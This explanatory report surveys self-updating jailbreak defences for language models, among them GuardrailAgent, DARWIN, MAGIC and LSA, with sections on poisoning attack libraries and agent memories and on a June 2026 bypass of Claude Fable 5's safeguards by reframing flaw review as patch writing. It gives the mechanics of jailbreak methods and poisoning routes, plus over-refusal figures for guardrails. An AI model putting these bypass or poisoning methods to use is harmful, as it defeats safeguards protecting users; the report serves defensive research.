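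In Sangfor's comparison, AdaptiveGuard's trigger never fired on false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice because the wording was ordinary, so it did not learn either threat. It marked only 20–60% of the examples of the other four threats as unusual. Sangfor's team still gave it all of SESG's training examples for those four. Some of its updates were faster than SESG's, but its final scores were lower.

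The comparison is unequal on the two silent threats because AdaptiveGuard had to detect them by itself, while SESG started from a human-written brief. A fair test of detection would run SESG's novelty score on the same traffic without help from customers or the blue team.

AdaptiveGuard shows why people need to confirm what such a trigger finds. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 33 of 954 plain prompts, or 3.5%. If a deployed system trained on such prompts as attacks, it could learn to block unusual but legitimate customers.

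### What SESG could not learn

Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats needed an update, and SESG handled 14 without the blue team taking over. That is about seven a month, roughly double the manual rate. With only 15 cases, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%, and the count excludes threats nobody noticed.

The failure involved an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, so two attempts produced poor examples and the blue team took over. AdaptiveGuard also learned attacks in Zulu more slowly than most other attacks. The Sandwich attack, which Cisco handled in three days, exploits the same weakness, so attackers already know to target less common languages.

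SESG also cannot learn to detect attacks that develop over several messages. It handles only single requests, or one request with its answer, because Sangfor's customers mostly use the system that way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SpecGuard* that each message in a multi-message attack may contain too little evidence for a filter that judges messages one at a time.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested seven multi-message attack methods on a small open model and found an average attack success rate of 74.9%. The strongest existing defence reduced it to 31.4%. Their own defence reduced it to 14.5% by making the model consider both an innocent and a hostile explanation of the whole conversation before each answer.

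Extending SESG would mean generating and checking whole conversations. Miah and colleagues did this by running five attack programs to produce 4,000 hostile conversations, then making a separate training example for each user message. Sangfor would also have to change how it detects threats. Its novelty score already covers each conversation as a whole, but a conversation made of ordinary messages on familiar subjects would probably score low. Sangfor found that most of its traffic consists of single messages, which is a sensible reason to start with them but weak evidence that attackers will keep using them.

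## GuardrailAgent: a defence that reads new attacks from the web

Sangfor's system starts learning an attack only after its blue team has found and confirmed it. GuardrailAgent, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany published in November 2026, looks for new attacks itself and doesn't retrain any model. It collects jailbreaks from the web in a library and compares each new prompt with them. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system caught 93.9% of jailbreaks in the main test. Nobody checks what enters the library, so updates are quick, but an attacker could add false examples.

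### The three stores and the order of checks

GuardrailAgent divides its attack library into three knowledge bases:

- about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from public collections;
- summaries of 30 research papers, each describing how an attack works;
- about 900 harmful answers that models gave to successful jailbreaks.

It checks each request in this order:

1. The system finds the three stored prompts most similar to the new one and refuses the request if the match is close.
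2. If not, a language model compares the prompt with the paper summaries and refuses it if it follows a known strategy.
3. If both checks pass, the protected model receives the prompt.
4. If the model answers instead of refusing, the system compares the answer with the stored harmful ones and blocks it if they are similar.

The stored prompts catch near copies, and the summaries can catch new wording of a known method.

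These checks are slow and expensive. The input checks take 6.8 seconds on average, and the output check takes another 3.6. A request that goes through all of them costs about $0.009, or about $45,000 a day for the invented service with 5 million daily requests.

### How the library grows

The operator decides how often GuardrailAgent searches the web, for example weekly or monthly. It searches arXiv for papers about jailbreaks of large language models, and a language model summarises those that present a major attack. To find prompts and answers, it searches dataset titles on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. It ranks the datasets by likes and downloads, then copies prompts and answers from the most popular ones.

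Chang and colleagues use popularity as a rough measure of quality. But a new dataset has had little time to collect downloads, so the ranking favours older attacks. Cisco's low credibility score for arXiv papers has a similar effect.

The library also grows through a feedback loop. When a prompt passes the input checks but the output check blocks the answer, the system saves that prompt as a candidate for the library. The input checks should then catch similar prompts later.

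To test the loop alone, the researchers started with an empty library and turned off the web search. Averaged over three runs, the share of attacks caught at the input rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts, roughly ten for each of the nine attack types in the test data. The system needed only a few examples to catch nearly all attacks built on fixed templates, because those prompts closely resemble one another. It did much worse against PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which a program keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

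The loop can learn only from attacks that the output check catches. In a separate test with a full library, the researchers used only jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The input checks missed 13.7% of these, and the output check caught only 15.9% of the ones they missed, so the loop would have learned nothing from about five in six of the jailbreaks that got past the input checks.

False alarms from the output check could do more harm. Suppose the invented service receives 500 working jailbreaks a day. At those rates, the loop would add about 11 real attacks to its candidates. If the output check wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, the loop would also add about 5,000 harmless prompts. Without a filter, more than 99% of the new entries would be harmless prompts, and each could cause the input check to refuse similar requests from other users.

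### What the 93.9% measures

The researchers used GuardrailAgent to protect ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, three models from 2023, because weak safety training makes the guardrail's contribution easier to see. But weak models also make the feedback loop look faster, because the loop learns only when the protected model gives a harmful answer. A current model would refuse more of the attacks, so the loop would need more attacks to collect the same number of examples.

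The 93.9% is for ChatGLM3-6B. Llama Guard 4, the best of the other guardrails in that test, caught 72.0%. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for GuardrailAgent, so part of GuardrailAgent's lead may come from flagging requests more readily.

The 93.9% is the average for the nine attack types from the JailbreakRadar benchmark. It excludes WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts from real conversations, of which GuardrailAgent caught 87.5%.

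Before the test, GuardrailAgent had already filled its library from the web, and much of that material concerned the attacks in the test:

| Test attack | Share caught on ChatGLM3-6B | Related material already in the library |
|---|---|---|
| AIM and DevMode (fixed role-play templates) | 100% each | Prompts from the collection that the templates come from |
| AutoDAN | 100% | Summary of its paper |
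| GCG | 93.8% | GCG prompts and a summary of the paper |
| TAP | 78.1% | Summary of its paper |
| PAIR | 75.6% | PAIR prompts and a summary of the paper |
| Encoding combined with a set opening | 99.4% | Summary of the paper it comes from |
| Encoding alone | 98.1% | None listed |
| GPTFuzz (automatic changes to a prompt) | 100% | None listed |
| WildJailbreak | 87.5% | None listed |

The library thus had related material on seven of the nine attack types behind the 93.9% figure. It may not have held the exact test prompts, but the figure mostly measures how well GuardrailAgent recognises familiar methods. PAIR still got through more often than any other attack type, even though the library had both PAIR prompts and a summary of the PAIR paper.

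The newest paper in the library is from August 2025, while the test attacks are mostly from 2023. A better test of a system meant to keep up with new attacks would freeze the library at some date and use only attacks that appeared later.

### A memory of rules

GuardrailAgent mostly stores examples, whereas the defence in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) stores rules that describe how an attack disguises a request and leave out the harmful subject. A rule might tell the model to refuse instructions requested through several layers of fictional characters, whatever the instructions are for.

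The memory starts empty. After the protected model answers, the same model rates how harmful the answer is from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or higher, the system writes a rule about the attack method and removes duplicates. For each new prompt, a language model names the disguise, if there is one, and the system retrieves up to two matching rules. It then decides whether to answer normally, refuse mildly or refuse outright.

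Hu and Hooi tested the defence on four attack types, sending attacks in batches of 20. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the success rate of an attack that hides requests in code fell from 57.0% to 1.4%. The 1.4% includes early attacks that succeeded before the memory had a rule.

The researchers ran each attack type separately, so the second batch used the same disguise as the first. The result supports Peng and colleagues' finding that a few examples can be enough to stop a known method, but it doesn't show how well the memory would work on a mix of attack types and ordinary requests. Some figures also look too low. One success in 520 test requests would be a rate of 0.19%, but Hu and Hooi report 0.1% for three attack types on Gemini. They may have averaged several runs.

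The memory also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a test of innocent prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, refusals rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% once the memory covered all four attack types. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the classifier that identifies the disguise rather than to the growing memory. But the classifier's mistakes have no effect until the memory holds a rule to apply, so both contribute.

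Hu and Hooi also state that the system withstands an attacker who combines disguises to avoid triggering a rule, but give no figures. The system makes about three times as many model calls as an unprotected model and takes 43% longer.

### EvoDefense and what it retrains

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) say in *EvoDefense* that their defence generalises to new attacks and models without retraining. The system does retrain its own guard model, though not the model it protects.

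A small classifier first sorts requests into safe and unsafe. Safe requests go straight to the protected model. For an unsafe one, the guard model writes a replacement prompt that summarises the request, names its risks and explains how to respond, so the protected model never receives the original. Another model scores the answer. If the score is too low, the guard model can try again using its earlier failures.

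During training, the system saves these attempts and pairs replacement prompts that worked well with ones that worked badly. It retrains the guard model after every 20 pairs. Li and colleagues froze the guard model for their tests and gave it no access to the saved examples. The tested version could therefore revise its response to a single request but could not use one user's attack to protect the next user.

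GuardrailAgent still held up reasonably well against an adaptive attack. AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that discovers jailbreak strategies by itself, had up to 20 rounds to get past each defended model. Across four open models, it succeeded on 5.6% to 11.3% of requests with the defence and 30.5% to 45.3% without it.

### Attacks the library has not seen

These systems can store an attack only after someone has published or used it. Hu and Hooi's system writes a rule only after the first attack has succeeded and the attacker has received the harmful answer. GuardrailAgent's loop is safer because it learns from answers it has blocked, but it depends on the output check to detect the harm.

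A stored attack is therefore useful mainly for the protection it gives against later variants. When Li and colleagues trained their classifier on GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, it missed between 9% and 19% of PAIR and TAP prompts, depending on the model under attack. After further training on TAP, it missed between 0.6% and 1.6% of the prompts from each attack. Training on TAP also helped the classifier catch nearly all PAIR prompts, probably because the two attacks work in similar ways. The same can't be assumed for an attack unlike any in the library.

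Chang and colleagues tested whether rewording could hide a known attack. A language model replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of 1,440 prompts, 16.1% got past the check against stored prompts, but the check against paper summaries caught most of these, and 3.3% got past both. Of the reworded prompts, 1.4% produced a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts.

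Rewording therefore made the attacks less effective. But the program reworded each attack only until it got past the first check. A real attacker would keep the versions that got a harmful answer and improve them, as Nasr and colleagues' attack programs did.

A defence can also produce its own attack variants. In *ShieldLearner*, Ni, Wang and Wang (2025) have a language model rewrite attacks that the system has already blocked until one gets through. The system then learns and saves that attack's pattern, without retraining a model. They report that no attack succeeded on GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o in a test of five attack types. But this test also overlapped with what the defence had already seen, because one of the five types was DAN and the system had learned from a large collection of DAN role-play templates.

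### How false examples get into the library

GuardrailAgent's library already contains mistakes that nobody planted. Chang and colleagues traced two false positives to ordinary prompts in a popular jailbreak collection. A prompt asking the model to act as a coding mentor led GuardrailAgent to flag a harmless request for a debugging exercise, and a prompt asking for a travel itinerary led it to flag a harmless request for a day's sightseeing in Rome. Piet and colleagues found the same problem in JailbreakHub.

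An attacker could do the same thing deliberately by publishing a dataset with "jailbreak" in the title, filling it with ordinary customer questions and inflating its likes and downloads. A paper that describes an ordinary writing format as a jailbreak might also get into the summaries. An attacker could also exploit the feedback loop by finding harmless prompts whose answers resemble the stored harmful ones, because the output check will save those prompts as attacks. The researchers did not test any of these methods.

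*Membrane* (2026) tests poisoning on a similar defence, which also stores examples and adds to them as it runs. The attackers could plant entries only through the normal learning process, after the system had learned from 80 clean examples. When 20% of the new material was false, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The poison had a limited effect because the system rarely retrieved the false entries and a checking step removed about a third of those it did retrieve.

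A stored false entry mostly affects requests that resemble it, and staff can read and delete it. Poison in a retrained classifier is harder to find and remove. Huang and colleagues almost completely disabled a guardrail by poisoning 1% of its training data, even though the defenders had also trained it on ordinary chatbot queries. They conclude that adding more harmless examples might prevent this only if they vastly outnumbered the attacks, which could slow every update.

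Automatically written rules have the same weakness. *WAPP* (2026) studies web application firewalls that learn from live traffic what normal input looks like, then block everything else. With clean traffic, the learned rules for one form field blocked all ten test attacks. When 1% of the traffic was poisoned, the measure of attacks getting through reached its maximum. The false positive rate stayed at zero, so an operator watching only for blocked customers would not have noticed. The proposed fix stopped the poisoning but pushed false positives above the study's 5% limit.

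### Poisoned memories and threat reports

AI agents that remember earlier tasks face a related problem. In the attack that *MemoryDojo* (2026) models, an agent reads a poisoned result from one of its tools, and its memory software saves the malicious content when the session ends. In a later session, the agent retrieves the entry and acts on it, even though the attacker is no longer involved. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier attacks of this kind, including one that used hostile web pages to plant instructions in the memory of web-search agents.

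Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents were easier to exploit when they saved and retrieved memories more aggressively, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks. A self-updating guardrail has to save new material readily, or it will learn slowly.

Attackers can also mislead the AI tools that read threat reports. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, wrote false technical articles about software flaws, each taking 30 to 60 minutes to write, and gave them to AI security agents. A typical article described a real flaw and gave a false explanation of why it could not be exploited. The agents rejected the false claim for all three well-known flaws. They accepted it every time for seven newer flaws, where the claim concerned how software behaves when it runs, which the agents could not see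 from the material they had. No agent tried to check the claim by examining the exact software version or running a test.

The researchers sometimes withheld accurate articles so that nothing contradicted the false one, which makes this close to a worst case. But accurate information is often scarce just after a flaw becomes public, when defenders most need help.

The acceptance rate fell from 100% to about zero in five practice challenges when the agents were told to separate claims they could check from those they could not. Reading several sources also helped if an accurate one existed. Park and colleagues recommend asking a person to review any plan that depends mainly on a claim the agent cannot verify.

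In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried scoring sources instead. They wrote a fake blog post claiming that a web address was harmless, when in their scenario an attacker planned to use it to spread malware. An AI system that read the post repeated the claim. When it was also given a credibility score, based on how well other documents supported the source and on its author's record, it responded that it had no reliable information.

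That was a better answer, but the test was very small. The scoring gives little credibility to a genuine first report by an unknown author, as Cisco's ranking formula can. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often their scoring would suppress such a report, and they assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the scoring.

Even honest sources cause errors when they conflict. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) linked contradictory information to failures in about 36% of cases for general-purpose models and 26% for security agents. An attacker may therefore be able to confuse the system with an unconvincing report, as long as it contradicts the accurate ones.

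### Making a guardrail block its own users

Poisoning can also shut out legitimate users. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows how an attacker can do this with specially written text or by poisoning a guardrail's training. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in the first method, the attacker adds the text to a template that the victim uses to write prompts, and the guardrail then rejects most of the victim's ordinary requests.

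The template attack affects only people whose templates the attacker has changed, and they can remove the text once they find it. Poisoning a shared attack library could block similar requests from everyone. The operator might also mistake the rise in blocked requests for a wave of attacks and let the system learn from those requests, which would make the problem worse.

### How much time a human check costs

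Sangfor's blue team spends about two hours confirming each threat and writing a brief. If GuardrailAgent searched for new papers once a week, it would find them an average of three and a half days after publication. A two-hour check would lengthen that delay by only about 2%. Skipping the check for material from the web is hard to justify, because one popular dataset could fill the library with false entries.

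The feedback loop, by contrast, can save a candidate as soon as the output check blocks an answer, so two hours of review could account for most of the delay. On the invented service, staff could not realistically read 5,000 wrongly flagged prompts a day one by one. The operator could group similar prompts, as Sangfor does, and review each group together.

The system could also give new entries less influence until someone has reviewed them. *Membrane* gives unreviewed entries a tenth of the normal weight, which stopped false entries from affecting decisions even when an attacker wrote them directly into the store. A guardrail could likewise use an unreviewed entry to send a request for closer inspection, but not to block it.

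Human reviewers can also be fooled. Jia and colleagues cite a study in which people could not tell AI-written threat reports from real ones, whatever their background. A reviewer should therefore test the claim as well as read it. For a jailbreak, that means putting several harmful requests into the prompt and running it on a model, as Piet and colleagues' active monitoring does. GuardrailAgent copies prompts from datasets without running them. An automated test would have removed the coding mentor and travel itinerary prompts without a person's help. It would not catch Huang and colleagues' doctored prompts, which work as jailbreaks, so someone would still have to check what a model learns from them.

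## DARWIN: a guardrail trained against its own evolving attacker

GuardrailAgent waits for attacks to appear. A defence that invented attacks itself could in principle block one before its first use, leaving no exposure window. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system built on this idea. DARWIN-Attack collects and invents jailbreak strategies, and the researchers retrain a guardrail, DARWIN-Guard, on the resulting attacks. DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public benchmarks, but its protection against future attacks depends on whether the attacks DARWIN-Attack invents resemble those people will think of.

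### How the attacker builds its pool

DARWIN-Attack keeps a pool of strategies, which are reusable ways of disguising a request. The pool starts with 50 and grows to 200:

1. The system collects candidates from public sources, such as technical documentation, community discussions and safety reports.
2. It makes more candidates by combining successful strategies, altering existing ones, and revising those that failed.
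3. It discards any candidate too close in meaning to a strategy already in the pool.
4. It tries the rest on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a sandbox, and admits those that succeed at least 80% of the time.

The choice of test model also limits which strategies the pool can contain. Hong and colleagues found that models sometimes resist an attack only because they cannot understand the rewritten request. A strategy that only a more capable model can follow would fail in the sandbox, even if it worked on the models that attackers most want to break.

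During an attack, the program applies one strategy and, if that fails, adds as many as two more on top of it. It also learns from the results which strategies work well in sequence.

### Training on both kinds of mistake

DARWIN-Guard starts as Qwen3Guard, an existing open guardrail. Qi and colleagues train it for 20 rounds on requests already labelled harmful or harmless. DARWIN-Attack rewrites each request up to 20 times, trying to get a harmful one past the guardrail or a harmless one flagged. It stops at the first success, or keeps the last attempt if none succeeds. Another language model then removes any rewrite that changed what the request asks for.

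The guardrail trains on the disguised requests and the originals together. Its objective is to minimise:

L(θ) = average of CE(G(x̃), y) + λ × average of CE(G(x), y)

Here x is the original request, x̃ the disguised version, y the correct label, and G the guardrail, whose adjustable numbers are θ. CE is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the guardrail assigned to the correct label, so the penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. Disguises that fool the guardrail therefore affect training most. The second term keeps the guardrail accurate on plainly worded requests, and the researchers set its weight, λ, to 1.

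Each disguised request keeps the original's label, so the guardrail never trains on its own predictions. This avoids the main weakness of self-training.

Most of the training examples are harmless:

| Examples in each round | Disguised | Original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless | 225 | 225 |

In DARWIN's training set, one request in ten is harmful in both columns, so the guardrail has to use the meaning of the request. If every disguised example were harmful, the guardrail could get them all right by flagging anything with an odd format. Here, that rule would be wrong on nine disguised requests in ten. Sangfor's system rewrites harmless requests for the same reason.

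In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without such examples. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, with no attacker rewriting the prompts. The model then answered only 49.6% of harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, down from 99.2%. It still answered 99.6% of plainly worded harmless prompts, so the style was causing the new refusals. With their full method, which also rewrites harmless requests, it answered 96.8% of the jailbreak-style ones.

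The balanced design discards a clue that could help in deployment. Few customers encode ordinary questions, so a strange format is probably some evidence of an attack. An operator could still use that clue by adding a signature that sends such requests for closer inspection.

### What the 95.0% covers

The 95.0% is the average share of harmful prompts that DARWIN-Guard flagged. The public model's download page, ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN Guard*, lists a lower average of 91.6% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 85.9% for Qwen3Guard.

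The list of nine shares eight benchmarks with the longer list. It adds one and omits four, including the two on which the guardrail scored lowest. These changes do not fully explain the difference, because the public figures for the eight shared benchmarks average 93.7%, and a perfect score on the ninth would raise this only to 94.4%. Some of the shared scores must therefore have improved. The lower figures are the safer guide for anyone who downloads the model.

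Both averages also combine easy and hard tests. The public model caught 99.8% of HarmBench and 99.7% of StrongREJECT, two collections of mostly plainly worded harmful requests, but 85.2% of the Semantic Router jailbreak set and 83.2% of JailbreakHub. The overall average therefore makes the guardrail look better against jailbreaks than it is.

DARWIN-Guard's starting point, Qwen3Guard, is another reason for caution. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91% on public benchmark prompts to 34% on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard was probably overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on some of their prompts. DARWIN-Guard inherits whatever Qwen3Guard learned, and all nine of its own benchmarks are public.

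DARWIN-Guard let through nearly 100% of harmless requests across six benchmarks, mostly school-type questions on subjects such as science and arithmetic. Those tests are too easy to separate good guardrails from mediocre ones. The six other guardrails that ZJU-Safety lists averaged between 98.9% and 100% on a similar set of 11 benchmarks.

Tests of over-refusal are more useful, because they consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous. DARWIN-Guard did best among the guardrails tested on both the safe prompts in XSTest and the harmless ones in JBB-Behaviors. Its harmless training examples came from OR-Bench, another collection built to measure over-refusal, which helps explain this result. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so even a guardrail with a perfect score could still wrongly flag about 1% of such requests.

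### How the defences from LSA and MAGIC fared

Two earlier systems also train an attacker and a defender against each other, but they retrain the protected model itself instead of a separate filter. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, LSA. GPT-4o extracts strategies from ten jailbreak papers, and an attacker model applies them and revises the ones that fail. The defender then learns to refuse the attacks that worked.

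Wang and colleagues ran two rounds, giving the attacker eight attempts at each request and counting a success if any attempt worked. In the first round the attacker's success rate rose from 55% to 73%, and retraining the defender cut it to 4%. In the second round the attacker reached 9%, and retraining cut that to 7%.

Wen and colleagues' MAGIC system starts its attacker with 20 known rewriting strategies, then uses reinforcement learning to improve attacker and defender in turn, rewarding each for beating the other. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.5% to 2.3%.

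Qi and colleagues ran DARWIN-Attack against the released versions of both defences, with up to 60 attempts at each request:

| Defended model | Attack success rate | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 2.8 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 6.3 |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1-8B | 97% | 12.5 |
| LSA | 92% | 20.6 |

This test is much harsher than the ones the defences had passed, because the attacker could keep adjusting after each refusal. Even so, an average of fewer than three attempts is very little resistance. Two of the DARWIN researchers also worked on MAGIC, so they are less likely to have set it up badly.

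The MAGIC result is especially informative because Wen and colleagues prove that a defender that gives its best response to every possible prompt will always answer safely, since it can always refuse. But training can only approximate this, and only on the prompts that the defender's own attacker writes. As training went on, the attacker had more trouble finding attacks that worked, and Wen and colleagues describe the contest as settling into an equilibrium. DARWIN-Attack then broke two of the three defended models on every request. The defender apparently still had many weaknesses that its own attacker could no longer find, and the same could happen to any guardrail whose developers judge it by its own attacker.

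### Whether the loop circles

If the attacker keeps producing versions of one trick, the defender learns to stop only that trick. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier report of this narrowing of attacks, using open models over four rounds of joint training. Its follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), reports that the narrowing recurred and examines six possible sources, including the defender's adaptation and the way the judge scores attacks.

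*GPT-Red* (2026) describes the same problem. Attackers trained against a single defender often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders helped, especially when they were strong against different kinds of attack, because the attacker had to look for each one's weakness.

Other evidence suggests that a changing defender can keep an attacker varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker that trained alone converged on a few themes, while one that trained alongside its defender kept producing a wider range. LSA's attacker also shifted from fiction and role-play to neutral technical language and indirect questions. Fiction and role-play fell from about 25% of its successful strategies in the first round to under 5% in the second, after the defender had learned to refuse them.

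DARWIN has some protection against circling. LSA and MAGIC store what the attacker has learned inside a model, which can forget old tricks as it trains. DARWIN stores its strategies in a list, so a successful one stays available. The list also kept getting more useful as it grew. Qi and colleagues measured DARWIN-Attack on HarmBench at seven sizes of the pool, and its success rate rose at every step:

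| Strategies in the pool | Success against GPT-5.5 | Success against YuFeng-XGuard, a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.5% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 150 | 86.2% | 95.7% |
| 200 | 92.5% | 99.0% |

Rewording old strategies would probably not have produced such a steady rise. But some of the added strategies came from public sources, so the table does not show how much the system's own inventions contributed.

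The pool of strategies can stay broad while the attacker uses only a small part of it. With 200 strategies, each starts with a 0.5% chance of following any other. Under the published settings, a single success raises that chance to about 9.5% for the pair that worked, and each later failure lowers it by only about a tenth. A few favoured pairs could therefore supply many of the 25 disguised harmful examples in a round. DARWIN also trains against one guardrail, an arrangement that often caused collapse in *GPT-Red*, although the attacker there was itself a model being trained. Counting the different strategies behind each round's examples would be an easy way to check for this narrowing.

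### Whether invented attacks anticipate real ones

All three systems improved against at least some attacks from outside their own loops. The first results column shows the success rate before training or, for DARWIN, at the guardrail's first saved version.

| Defence | Outside attack | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% |
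| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| LSA | Simple Adaptive Attack | 100% | 38% |
| DARWIN-Guard | 30 held-out strategies | 54% | 26% |

Training against invented attacks clearly helps a defence stop outside attacks too, but in most rows at least a quarter of the outside attacks still succeeded at the end. The MAGIC and LSA rows also use published attacks that predate the defence, so they do not test whether it can anticipate new ones.

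The DARWIN row comes from a more careful test. Qi and colleagues set aside whole attack families whose mechanisms differed from those in training, and used software and manual review to remove near-duplicates. But "unseen" means only that their own training left those families out, and Qwen3Guard may have been exposed to similar attacks before DARWIN's training began. The researchers also fixed the prompts in advance. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 78% of the time.

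JailbreakHub is a rough test of how well a guardrail catches attacks that people really wrote. In the public results, 20 rounds of training against invented attacks raised the share caught from 80.4% for Qwen3Guard to 83.2% for DARWIN-Guard. All the scores on this benchmark are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a sample of 250 prompts, so the gain would be only seven prompts. Piet and colleagues found that the collection's labels are unreliable, so a perfect score may not be achievable or even desirable. The gain on the Semantic Router set was larger, from 74.8% to 85.2%.

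The best argument for self-generated attacks is that human attackers also recombine old ideas. FAR.AI's red-teamer broke two leading models mostly by combining published techniques well, and a program can try combinations far faster than a person. MAGIC's attacker learned to combine strategies it had first encountered separately. LSA's attacker found a way to split a request into a series of technical questions. This closely resembles a published type of multi-message attack that was not in LSA's ten papers, but the attacker was a recent reasoning model, so it may have seen that attack in its original training data.

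Recombination is less likely to anticipate attackers who invent something new. AISI's expert needed a new jailbreak to break the stronger of the two models the institute compared, and known combinations have already stopped working on well-defended systems. The quality of the attacker model also matters. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter attacker reached a success rate of 8% after the first round, compared with 73% for the larger reasoning model. DARWIN generates and revises its strategies with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, so a stronger model might invent attacks that DARWIN-Guard has never faced.

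DARWIN-Guard is public, so outsiders can measure how many jailbreaks published since its release get past it. Qi and colleagues have also released the strategy pool. Attackers can use it too, but it would let testers separate later jailbreaks that the system had already invented from those it had not. If the guardrail caught the jailbreaks the system had not invented nearly as often as the others, that would be good evidence that training on invented attacks prepares it for new ones.

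## The Claude Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 and how jailbreaks are reported and rated

Even a guardrail trained on thousands of invented attacks will miss some that outsiders find, and its developer can fix those gaps only after hearing about them. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to rate the finding, and within days the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. The industry has since drafted two rating scales, but most people who find a jailbreak still have no good place to report it.

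### From launch to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Amazon, one of those partners, also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

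Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing the newly released Fable 5, according to *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan's (2026) reconstruction for Fortune. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

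Accounts of Amazon's role conflict. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Financial Times report that Jassy raised only broader concerns about leading models.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic received a formal export-control order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

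The order required a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### When Anthropic received the report

Nobody has published the date when Amazon first told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan say only that it did so promptly. In *‘Fix this code’*, another Fortune report, Kahn (2026) says the date was still unclear on 15 June.

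The other evidence narrows the date of the report to a window of about three days. If the researchers tested the released version of Fable 5, they cannot have reported the bypass before 9 June. Anthropic said in its statement on the evening of 12 June that it had already reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She implies in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she had it before the order, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) places her involvement after the shutdown. Either way, Anthropic probably had the report for three days at most before the shutdown.

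The bypass was therefore available to the public for a little over three days, until the withdrawal. The repaired version returned 19 days later. Those 19 days also included government testing and a political negotiation, so they are a poor measure of how quickly a developer can retrain a filter. Anthropic has not said how long the retraining took.

Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for jailbreaks, but the warning here came from an outside company.

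### What the bypass gave

The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but wrote patches when they asked it to repair the code instead. Moussouris says the researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker with a copy of someone else's code could ask for repairs, compare the two versions and learn where the original is weak.

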